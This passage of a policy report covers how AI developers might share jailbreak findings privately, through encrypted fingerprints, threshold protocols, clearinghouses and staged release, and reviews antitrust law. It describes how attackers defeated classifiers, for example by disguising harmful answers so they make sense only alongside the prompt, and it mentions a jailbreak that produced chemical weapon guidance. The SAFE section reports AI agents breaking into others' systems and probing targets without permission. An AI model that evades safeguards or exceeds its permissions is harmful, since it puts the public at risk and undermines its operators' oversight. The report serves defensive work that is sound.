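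Gill and colleagues acknowledge that α is a budget for each bit. They leave the choice of value to each organisation's privacy team, though they suggest 2 to 2.5 for sharing within an organisation. They argue that some protection is better than none, and that discarding the size of each number makes the text hard to reconstruct. But they didn't test this, and they call reconstruction attacks an "orthogonal" concern.

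#### Turning embeddings back into text

Other researchers have reconstructed text from full embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which uses one model to predict the text and another to correct the prediction repeatedly by comparing its embedding with the original text's embedding. The best version recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), Elaasar and Lopes used the same method on newer commercial embeddings, with at most five corrections. They recovered 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from an OpenAI model's embeddings, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

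All the reconstruction attacks surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) need either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. Every member of an exchange would have the model, because they need it to make fingerprints.

Adding noise to embeddings protects the text less than it once seemed to. Wang, Cui and colleagues (*Denoising-Aware Inversion*, 2026) trained a system to remove the noise before reconstructing the text. On noisy embeddings of toxic prompts, one of several datasets they tested, it scored 0.89 on a measure of word overlap where 1 is perfect. Vec2Text scored the same without noise, but only 0.56 when trained on noisy embeddings.

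Storing the numbers less precisely seems to help more. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025), rounding each number to eight bits cut Vec2Text's score on one dataset from 59 to 19 out of 100, with no loss of search quality. BinaryShield keeps only one bit per number, which should make reconstruction even harder. But the Vec2Text model in the eight-bit test had not been trained on rounded embeddings, and an attacker who prepared for the rounding would probably do better, as Wang and colleagues did with noise.

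None of these experiments tried to recover text from single bits, some of them randomly flipped, so they don't show how much text a BinaryShield fingerprint reveals. Long prompts are probably safer than short ones. When Seputis and colleagues repeated the original experiments, Vec2Text scored 95 on questions of about 16 tokens but only 8 on news articles cut to 128 tokens. In theory, a 768-bit fingerprint at α = 2 can also carry at most about 363 bits of information about the prompt. English text contains very roughly one bit per letter, so this might be enough to identify the exact wording of a 60-word prompt, but not of a 1,000-word one. However, a competitor could learn something valuable from the gist alone.

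Using SimHash instead wouldn't solve the privacy problem. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) reports attacks on two systems that use similarity-preserving hashes. One was FLoC, an advertising system that Google tested on tens of millions of users before abandoning it. The researchers reconstructed parts of people's browsing history from the hashes. *Locality Sensitive Hashing with Extended Differential Privacy* (2020) argues that such hashes offer no strong privacy guarantee by themselves, and that revealing the hash function weakens privacy further. All members of an exchange would need to know the function.

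### Comparing attacks without sending fingerprints

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their lists have in common without revealing the rest. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) applies it to data about cyberattacks. D and C could use a common version that relies on powers:

1. Each developer hashes its attacks into numbers and picks a secret exponent, *d* for D and *c* for C.
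2. D raises each of its numbers to the power *d* and sends the results. C raises them to the power *c* and returns them in the same order.
3. C raises its own numbers to the power *c* and sends them in random order. D raises them to the power *d*.
4. D looks for values that appear in both lists. An attack *x* that both developers have seen gives *x*ᶜᵈ either way.

C can't test guesses against D's values because it doesn't know *d*. D learns which of its attacks C has seen, but if C also shuffles the values it returns in step 2, D learns only how many attacks both have seen. D could still add guessed attacks to its list, so C should limit the length of that list.

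This method finds only exact matches. To catch edited copies, the developers could ignore capitals and punctuation and compare overlapping runs of, say, eight words instead of whole prompts. A 300-word prompt has 293 such runs, and replacing one word changes at most eight of them. The developers would then recognise a lightly edited jailbreak, or the same one with a new request pasted in, but not a full paraphrase.

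To find paraphrases, they could compare BinaryShield's bits under encryption. D would encrypt each of its 768 bits separately with ElGamal, under a key that only D holds. Wherever C's bit is 1, C turns D's ciphertext into an encryption of 1 minus D's bit, and it leaves the other ciphertexts unchanged. Each ciphertext now contains a 1 if the two bits differ and a 0 if they agree. C adds them up, mixes in fresh randomness and returns the result, which D decrypts to learn how many bits differ. C never sees D's bits, so D doesn't need to flip any.

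D would learn one such number for every prompt in C's log. D could work out C's bits by sending made-up fingerprints and watching how the numbers change. To prevent this, C would need to limit the number of queries and ask for a proof that every ciphertext contains a 0 or a 1.

### A secret key split among several servers

Five developers form ten pairs, so a shared database would be more convenient than comparing lists pair by pair. The developers could use a secret key to convert their attacks into codes, and the database could flag codes that appear more than once. But if every developer knew the key, any of them could guess an attack, compute its code and check whether the database contained it.

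The members can avoid this by leaving the key with a server that helps to calculate each code without seeing the attack. Suppose the attack hashes to *x* and the key is *k*:

1. D picks a random number *r* and sends *x*ʳ.
2. The server raises this to the power *k* and returns the result.
3. D undoes its own exponent, *r*, which leaves *x*ᵏ. It hashes this value to get the code.

For example, modulo 23, let *x* = 8, *r* = 3 and *k* = 5. D sends 8³ = 6, and the server returns 6⁵ = 2. Raising to the power 4 undoes the power 3 here, because powers repeat every eleven steps and 3 × 4 = 12, which is one more than eleven. D therefore calculates 2⁴ = 16, which equals 8⁵.

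The server receives only a random-looking number, and D never learns the key. The server can also limit how many codes each member requests. With a limit of 1,000 requests a month, a member would need about 83 years to test a million guesses.

If someone stole the key, this limit would no longer apply, so the members can split the key among several servers by secret sharing. No server ever holds the whole key. D sends *x*ʳ to all of them and combines enough of their replies to get the same result.

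#### Screening DNA orders with SecureDNA

SecureDNA already uses this method to check orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. Both the orders and the list have to stay secret, because an order can contain a customer's trade secrets and the list could help someone evade the screening or make a weapon. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) rejected ordinary hashes because either side could hash every plausible sequence and look for matches. Their example has five key servers, any three of which can respond to a request.

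A DNA manufacturer's software cuts each order into overlapping pieces at least 30 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) long and converts them into codes with the servers' help. The database compares these with the codes for dangerous sequences. It also includes codes for some predicted variants, so exact matching can find some modified versions. AI developers could similarly add paraphrases of known jailbreaks, but they couldn't cover every wording.

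In a test on 67 million base pairs from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China, SecureDNA would have refused 0.41% of the genes, all closely related to a listed hazard. Baum and colleagues report that checking a typical order takes less time than loading most web pages, and that the prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. An exchange of attack codes would probably be affordable too.

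The system has also had weaknesses outside the cryptography. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that its login procedure didn't let the servers reliably identify who was contacting them. An attacker who lured a manufacturer's software into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that manufacturer and get around the limits on requests. The researchers built a working demonstration of the attack, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the flaw. SecureDNA's team told them that it also monitors for suspicious behaviour, and that keeping the list secret matters mainly for newly discovered hazards, since most of the others are already public. Keeping a list of jailbreaks secret probably also matters mainly for new ones, for the same reason.

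If the five developers ran the key servers themselves, a group large enough to meet the threshold could collude to test unlimited guesses. It would be better for independent organisations to run at least some of the servers.

### Revealing an attack only after enough reports

The shared database reveals when two members submit the same code, even if the members would prefer to keep an attack hidden until more of them have seen it. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) presents a protocol that reveals a match only when at least a set number of members hold the same item. Below that number, the aggregator can't detect the match.

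The protocol uses secret sharing in an unusual way, because the hidden value is always zero. Suppose the threshold is three. Each member uses a keyed function to turn an attack into the coefficients of a curve, so members with the same attack get the same curve. For one attack, the curve might be:

*f*(*x*) = 0 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

Each member sends the aggregator one point on the curve. A sends 8, B sends 22 and C sends 42. The aggregator combines them with the multipliers 3, −3 and 1, as in the earlier example of Shamir's method, and gets 24 − 66 + 42 = 0. The zero shows that all three have the same attack. If C's point came from a different attack and was 60, the result would be 18, and the aggregator would learn nothing about any of the attacks. (A wrong combination could also give zero by chance, but real systems use numbers so large that this almost never happens.)

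The aggregator also has to know which points to combine, because each member may submit thousands. The keyed function assigns each attack a position in a table, and members fill the empty positions with random numbers. Two of a member's attacks may be assigned the same position, so members repeat the process with 20 differently arranged tables, which reduces the chance of missing a match to less than one in a trillion. When the aggregator finds a match, it sends the position to each member involved, and the member looks up which of its attacks it put there.

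Arpaci and colleagues tested the protocol on a week of network logs from 54 Canadian institutions, looking for outside internet addresses that had contacted at least three of them within an hour. On average, 33 institutions had data for a given hour, and the largest list had about 144,000 addresses. Finding the matches took an average of 170 seconds and at most 438 seconds on a server with 80 processor cores. Five developers would need far less computing, because there are only ten ways to choose three of them, compared with 5,456 ways to choose three institutions from 33.

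In the simpler version of the protocol, all members share a key that the aggregator doesn't have. If a member gave the aggregator the key, it could test guesses against everyone's points. A second version splits the key among several key holders and is secure as long as at least one of them doesn't collude with the aggregator. Preparing the points takes about ten times as long in this version, but a member can act as the aggregator.

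Both versions assume that members follow the rules, and neither can detect invented submissions. With a threshold of three, D could submit a guess and learn whether at least two others have seen that attack. If B submitted the same guess, B and D could learn whether at least one other member had seen it. A stricter protocol could stop members from tampering with messages, but not from submitting guesses. The members could limit the number of submissions and require each one to come from a committed test log that an auditor can sample.

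A high threshold also delays warnings. With a threshold of three, C and D could both be attacked with the same jailbreak and never learn that the other had seen it. A threshold of two would alert them as soon as both had submitted it, but it would also let any member check a guess without an accomplice. For five developers, two is probably the better choice, because a third report would come only after most of the group had seen the attack. If only D has seen an attack, no matching scheme will warn the others, so D has to decide whether to tell them.

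## When defenders need the attack itself

From the total of 125 successes, D learns that its model fails more often than the others, but not what to change. If a fingerprint matches, D learns that C has seen the same attack, but not how to stop it. This is the main objection to concealed sharing. How serious it is depends on how many real examples a developer needs to block an attack, and whether a description would work instead.

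### How far one example goes

A developer can do a lot with very few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave defenders one successful example of each of six attack strategies, then measured how well they blocked further attacks. The best method had three steps:

1. A language model summarised the strategy behind the example and wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
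2. The team trained a classifier on the example, the imitations and a set of harmless prompts.
3. They adjusted the classifier so that it would refuse about as many harmless prompts as before.

On average across three target models, this cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of altered versions the defenders had not seen by 93.6%. Without the imitations, the average success rate after training was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Simple text filters written from the same examples also stopped most repeat attacks, but were much less effective against altered versions.

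Those tests used older models and published attacks, but more recent evidence comes from a commercial product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated its jailbreak classifier since April 2026. When a new technique appears, staff spend about two hours confirming it, writing a description and collecting at least 30 examples. AI models turn these into rewriting rules and apply them to a stock of ordinary requests to produce about 4,000 training examples. An improved classifier is ready in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

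In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The AI models couldn't write the language well enough to produce good imitations of the attack. For an attack like that, a developer would probably need many more real examples, and its competitors might be the best source.

Protection against one technique carried over only partly to another. Sangfor's classifier initially had an F1 score of 58 out of 100 on requests disguised as mathematical symbols. The score was 69 after five updates aimed at other threats, and the update aimed at this technique raised it to 97. A developer that has never seen a technique therefore can't count on its other defences to stop it.

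A developer could try to invent new attack techniques itself. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a classifier that trains continuously on attacks from an AI system built to devise them, and that catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine benchmarks. A developer with such a system would need fewer attacks from its rivals. But benchmarks mostly test for known attacks, so a high score is weak evidence that the classifier would catch techniques the attacking system did not produce.

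Defenders also need harmless examples. Before its role-play update, Sangfor's classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but only because it blocked most role-play prompts, including 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it blocked under 2% of the harmless prompts and still caught 98% of the harmful ones. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks are of little use to an attacker, so the members could share them freely as long as they don't come from real users.

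### What a description can do

A redacted description of an attack includes the kind of trick used, its severity and the safeguards it defeats, but leaves out the wording. This can be enough for defenders when the fault is in the design of a safeguard.

Anthropic's classifiers are an example. They learn mainly from artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to block, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used attacks collected by its red team to decide how readily the first stage of one version should flag a conversation. Red-teaming also exposed a design fault in the previous generation, which checked the prompt and the answer separately. An attacker could get the model to disguise a harmful answer in a way that made sense only alongside the prompt.

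Anthropic fixed this with a classifier that reads both together. Red-teamers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is about half the rate, although two is too few for a precise comparison. Without seeing any attacks, another developer whose system has the same fault could make the same change after reading a one-sentence description.

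A description of an attack is only a starting point for fixing a gap in what a classifier has learned. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) is a defence that regularly searches for new jailbreak research and condenses each paper into a short entry on the attack strategy. It also draws on collections of actual jailbreak prompts and responses, so it doesn't show that summaries alone are enough. If a description is detailed enough for a defender to reconstruct the attack, a skilled attacker who obtained it could do the same.

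### Public, controlled and closed stores

Existing stores of attacks differ in what they release and to whom.

| Store | What it releases | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Test requests, attack prompts and evaluation settings | Anyone |
| MLCommons, public part | Overall grades, pooled results, scoring rules and error rates | Anyone |
| MLCommons, protected part | Attack prompts, model responses and scoring records | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers |
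| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreak repositories | Member firms |

JailbreakBench is the most open of these benchmarks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes the JailbreakBench test set as ten categories with ten harmful behaviours in each. Researchers who submit an attack must also publish the prompts. This lets anyone repeat the test, but it also lets developers train their models on the published prompts.

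MLCommons published some details of its October 2026 benchmark and restricted others. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, applied 12 known attacks to 264 harmful requests and tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They left one attack out of the results because of a problem with the evaluator. Under attack, the models' rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. The public can see each model's overall result, but not which attacks the team used or how each model did on each kind of harm. A member organisation has reviewed the attack code under controlled conditions.

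The team treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than its typical harm. They applied this standard even to totals. For weapons capable of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, experts advised that separate results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons plans to publish those once it can give reliable margins of error.

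Under these rules, a developer whose model does badly should learn in general terms how it failed, while the test prompts stay protected. This suits a benchmark but is less helpful to an engineer fixing a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is more useful to the engineer because members share the attacks themselves, but outsiders can't judge the results.

### The case for a clearinghouse

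Many attacks never enter any of these stores because the people who find them have no good way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. The two tried the reporting tools inside Google's product and found no way to describe a method and no promise of a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

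OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons only from researchers admitted to their bug-bounty programmes. The programmes' non-disclosure agreements make the attacks that work on the most models among the hardest to share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many researchers avoid the programmes and post their findings on social media instead.

Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong approach, because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The results from Peng and colleagues and from Sangfor support their reply where a separate classifier guards the model. Google's argument is stronger for weaknesses in the model itself, because retraining a large model takes much longer than retraining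 a small classifier.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to immediately loosen their non-disclosure agreements with researchers and start routinely sharing jailbreak data with one another, including datasets for training safeguards. The agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could tell governments and other affected developers what they found, and publish a general account after a fix.

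In the longer term, the two propose an independent clearinghouse with four functions:

- **Receiving reports.** It would accept attacks all year from researchers whose identity it had checked.
- **Grading.** It would rate severity on one scale, with outside specialists checking the most serious outputs.
- **Coordinating fixes.** It would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows reasonable time for repairs. It could also host shared datasets for training classifiers.
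- **Publishing and paying.** After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics such as each model's time to fix.

The model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to affected companies since 1988.

The evidence for the proposal varies in strength, from exclusions set by company policy to an anecdote about one unanswered email. Most of it concerns reports from outsiders, so it shows little about how well developers warn each other. It still matters to the five developers, because an attack that an outsider couldn't report may be missing from all their test logs, in which case encrypted pooling wouldn't reveal it.

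### FLARE-AI and SAFE

Two projects from the summer of 2026 would build parts of such a system. FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that sends one report of a flaw to everyone affected. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The tool's form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and produces a report that software can read. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), reviewed 12 existing reporting forms and proposals and found little sharing of flaws between AI developers.

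FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, among other organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review each report and, if it warrants action, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw an identifier in the public catalogue that security teams already use. At its launch in July, however, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It delivers reports but doesn't pay researchers or make developers respond, so it is not a full clearinghouse.

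SAFE, the exchange proposed by the NVIDIA-led alliance, mainly covers incidents involving AI agents. Members would report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a target after its operator suspected it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the draft deadlines: a confidential report within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would have to keep the evidence, including prompts and records of the agent's actions.

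A jailbreak that a red team finds in an ordinary test would probably fall outside these rules, but SAFE's planned outputs are still relevant to jailbreaks. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could publish reusable tests and detection rules, which would let a company benefit from an incident without reading the original records. That benefit may be limited, since fixed text filters in tests by Peng and colleagues worked much better on previously seen attacks than on altered ones.

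SAFE also lacks the most important potential contributors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The draft offers companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. In September the alliance's page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Something like SAFE is needed, though. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, concludes that current arrangements don't reliably ensure that the industry learns from such incidents.

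### The dangers of a store of working attacks

A clearinghouse can read the exploits it holds, so they could be stolen or leaked from it. The danger grows with the number of organisations that hold an exploit and how long they hold it. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking an exploit in any month. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if five companies hold it for six months, but only about 2% if two companies hold it for one month. A clearinghouse should therefore limit both the number of recipients and how long they keep the exploit.

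Vetting reduces the number of people who can leak an attack. The clearinghouse could release exploits only to named security staff and keep a record of who opened what. It could also give each recipient a slightly different wording, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its recipient, although a careful leaker could reword the text first.

An embargo limits publication while developers make repairs, but some will finish before others. Ending it when the first developer has a fix leaves the others' models exposed, while waiting for everyone can let one slow company keep the public uninformed for months. A fixed date, with extensions only for a stated reason, gives slow companies some incentive to hurry. Sangfor's experience suggests that a small classifier can be ready in a day, but a developer with a larger system would need longer for testing and release.

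Deleting an exploit once developers have patched it leaves less for a thief to steal, but it also makes later defences harder to maintain. Sangfor retrains its classifier on all the examples it has kept, because protection against old attacks could otherwise fade. A newly pretrained model may also be vulnerable to different jailbreaks from its predecessor, so developers need old attacks to retest it. As a reasonable compromise, the clearinghouse could delete its copy when every affected developer confirms a fix, while each developer keeps what it needs for testing. This would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can patch every downloaded copy and an attack may remain useful for as long as people run the model.

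Developers could also tune their safeguards to the known attacks without making the safeguards much stronger. Maple and colleagues point out that a model can learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. This may partly explain why three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The clearinghouse can detect such tuning by keeping some variants of each attack secret and testing every fix against both these variants and harmless lookalikes.

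Finally, a malicious member could corrupt the store by labelling harmless prompts as attacks, which would make its rivals' classifiers start refusing ordinary customers. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before retraining begins, partly to prevent such poisoning. The members should keep the same check even if they automate the rest.

### What each defensive task needs

The objection to concealed sharing is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

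| Task | Totals | Fingerprints | Redacted descriptions | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking trends | Enough for known categories | Show that one attack is spreading | Help to define new categories | Unnecessary |
| Setting priorities | Show how common a weakness is | Show whether others have seen an attack | Usually enough, if they include severity | Confirm that one's own model is affected |
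| Detecting attacks | No direct use | Find copies and some rewordings in logs | Help staff write their own examples | Best material for training a classifier |
| Patching | No direct use | No direct use | Enough for some design faults | Usually necessary |
| Retesting | Show whether the overall rate has fallen | No direct use | Guide the writing of new tests | Necessary to repeat the original attack |

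Sharing may help developers most with detection. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that flags unusual prompts and learns from them, reaching its best performance after a median of two updates. But when Ming and colleagues tested the classifier on two new kinds of misinformation, it flagged none of the requests as unusual, because they looked like ordinary traffic, and so it never adapted. With a warning from another company, its operator would have known what to look for.

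### A staged release

The members can combine these kinds of data by starting with totals and releasing more only when there is a reason. A possible set of rules is:

| Stage | What triggers it | What members release | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The monthly schedule | Totals | All members |
| 2 | A total doubles, two members report the same attack, or one member finds a critical attack | A redacted description | All members |
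| 3 | A member believes that it is exposed and asks for help | One working example | Named security staff at that member |
| 4 | The first fix fails | About 30 examples | The same staff |
| 5 | The affected members have fixed the weakness, or the embargo ends | A general account, without prompts | The public |

Suppose the pooled number of successful role-play attacks rises from 125 to 260. The noise added to hide individual tests is far too small to explain this increase, so stage 2 begins. The pooled number doesn't show whose count rose, so the rules would have to require any member whose own count rose sharply to send the clearinghouse a description of the attack. The clearinghouse would pass it on without naming the source. If a member stayed silent, only an audit of its log would reveal this.

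If a match shows that C and D have both seen an attack, each already has its own version of the text. They can compare fixes, but A, B and E still need the warning. After reading the description, B might find that its safeguards already cover the attack, while A and E ask for an example. Four companies would then have the exploit instead of five. The clearinghouse can't check B's conclusion by trying the attack on B's model without giving B access to the prompt, which would pass through B's servers.

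Stage 3 releases a single example because Peng and colleagues found that one can be enough if the developer generates its own imitations. If that fails, stage 4 releases 30 examples, the minimum that Sangfor uses. After each fix, the clearinghouse would test the model with variants it had held back.

Sharing a critical attack shouldn't depend on a match or a rise in the totals, because neither may ever happen if only D has seen the attack. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can cause serious damage, because the damage may come before the fix. D should therefore send a description the same day and offer the exploit to any member that appears exposed.

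Even with this exception, a staged release is slower than sending every attack to every member at once. Firms that already exchange whole repositories under the Forum's agreement would gain little from the extra steps for the attacks in those repositories. The design is more useful for attacks these firms still withhold, or for companies outside the agreement that would share a total with a competitor but not working exploits.

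## Rules, law and incentives for the members

A staged release works only if the members follow its rules, and software can enforce only some of them, such as rejecting a count that is out of range. The members have to settle other questions by contract before the first round, such as which companies may join, how to punish one that lied, and whether to obey a court order to open a submission.

### Who may join

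A larger exchange hides each member's count better, but each additional company could leak an exploit. The Frontier Model Forum has stayed small, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to it.

An exchange could let smaller companies take part in the combined totals but share exploits only with members that have a record of handling them safely. To join, a company would have to run the common tests, accept audits and pay a deposit that it loses if it cheats. The membership criteria should be in writing, because rivals that shut out a competitor without a good reason risk an antitrust claim.

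Companies under common ownership should count as one member. If A bought B, it would know two of the five counts and hold two of the five key shares. With a 4-of-5 key, A would then need two accomplices instead of three to open a submission.

#### Members from rival countries

Attacks cross borders, so American and Chinese developers might both gain from sharing safety test results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of such cooperation. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile participant a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper concludes that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable areas for rivals to cooperate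 on.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Similarly, rival organisations could develop and inspect the software for an encrypted exchange together without sharing any test results.

Pooling results would be riskier, because companies from one country could combine their counts, or their government could order them to. If A, B and C were American and D and E were Chinese, the Americans could subtract their 49 successes from 125 and learn that the Chinese companies had 76. The Chinese companies could work out the American total in the same way. Encryption would still hide each company's count from the other country, but not the national total.

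### Departures, thefts and cheating

| Event | A possible rule | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A member leaves | It gives a month's notice, and the others replace their key shares | The next total may reveal its earlier count |
| Someone steals a key share | The member reports the theft within a day, and everyone replaces their shares | A thief with enough old shares can still open old submissions |
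| A member is sold or goes bankrupt | The others replace their shares, so the buyer's copy is useless | The buyer may get exploits that the member received |
| An audit finds false verdicts | An outside arbitrator decides whether it was fraud and sets the penalty | Correcting the total reveals the size of the error |

Suppose an audit shows that D submitted 5 instead of 55. If the exchange corrects the published total from 75 to 125, anyone who knows that the arbitrator penalised D can work out that D's figure was false by 50. The exchange could instead mark that month's total as unreliable without correcting it.

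The arbitrator should be independent because the other members compete with the accused company and might benefit from its expulsion.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private parties can sue.

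Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to cooperation between AI developers.

| Joint activity | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming each other's models, sharing incident reports | Probably low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason and allow it |
| Exchanging release dates or pricing plans | Higher | Rivals could coordinate without an explicit agreement |
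| Agreeing to pause development after a failed test | High | A court could treat it as restricting output |
| Setting a minimum price to pay for safety work | Very high | It is price fixing |
| Leaving business customers to one developer and consumers to another | Very high | It divides the market |

A developer is safe under antitrust law if it pauses on its own, because it has made no agreement, or if the law requires it to pause. A contract between developers to pause together is risky. Felstead thinks they might have an argument for the rule of reason if an independent auditor applied objective tests and told everyone when to pause.

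This matters to the exchange because the members might want to act on their total. If they agreed to delay new models whenever the pooled rate exceeded 5%, the total would serve the same purpose as Felstead's auditor, and encrypting it wouldn't make the agreement any safer. Some developers are interested in joint pauses. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay saying the company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

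#### Whether encrypted totals help

Encrypted totals reduce the risk from exchanging sensitive information. A total of 125 reveals no release dates, customers or prices, and it would be hard to use to coordinate any of them. But the companies still have an agreement, and encryption doesn't cover what their staff say when they meet to run it.

Totals could also weaken competition on safety. C might see that it compares well and decide it can spend less on safeguards. A court applying the rule of reason could count that as a harm.

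Encryption could also make an exchange look suspicious, since investigators can't see what the members submitted. The members should therefore publish the software and the list of questions it answers, and keep minutes of their meetings.

Developers disagree publicly about how serious the antitrust problem is. Just Security quotes testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's director that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify rivals that copy their models, and had not discussed how to counter the copying. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The two statements may refer to different activities, and sharing safety findings is less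 risky than acting together against another company.

#### Felstead's remedies

Felstead proposes two changes to legislation and two steps that the agencies could take without Congress.

Felstead's first proposal is to expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover safety pauses. The Act already guarantees that joint research under a contract is judged by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks the Act probably already covers jointly designed red-teaming.

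According to Just Security, this law is probably not much use for AI security, because researchers often need to cooperate quickly and without a formal contract. That objection is weaker for a monthly exchange, which would have a contract and fixed rules. The five developers could notify the authorities before the first round, though this wouldn't help them share an urgent exploit with a company outside the contract.

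His second proposal is an antitrust exemption for sharing information about AI risks, like the one that already exists for cybersecurity.

The agencies could also write new guidelines on cooperation between competitors that explicitly protect safety research. They withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Restoring the old text would do little for the largest developers, because one of its safe zones covered only companies with a combined market share of 20% or less.

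Finally, developers could ask the Justice Department to review their plan. The department can say that it doesn't intend to sue, but it can still sue later. Neither guidelines nor a review would stop a private lawsuit.

### The law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. It concerns threats to information systems and the data on them, so test results about an attack that steals data through an AI agent might qualify, but results about a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon probably wouldn't. Just Security concludes that the law doesn't cover the current risks from AI.

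The law's future is also uncertain. It has lapsed several times in two years, and its protections were due to expire on 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the law again briefly.

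A separate U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create an exemption for AI. It covers information about specified dangers, including chemical, biological and cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI systems. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

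An encrypted exchange would easily meet the last condition, because a member that receives only a total has little to misuse. But the bill wouldn't cover every jailbreak. Attacks that produce mildly offensive text fall outside the dangers it lists, so members should keep those results separate or leave them out.

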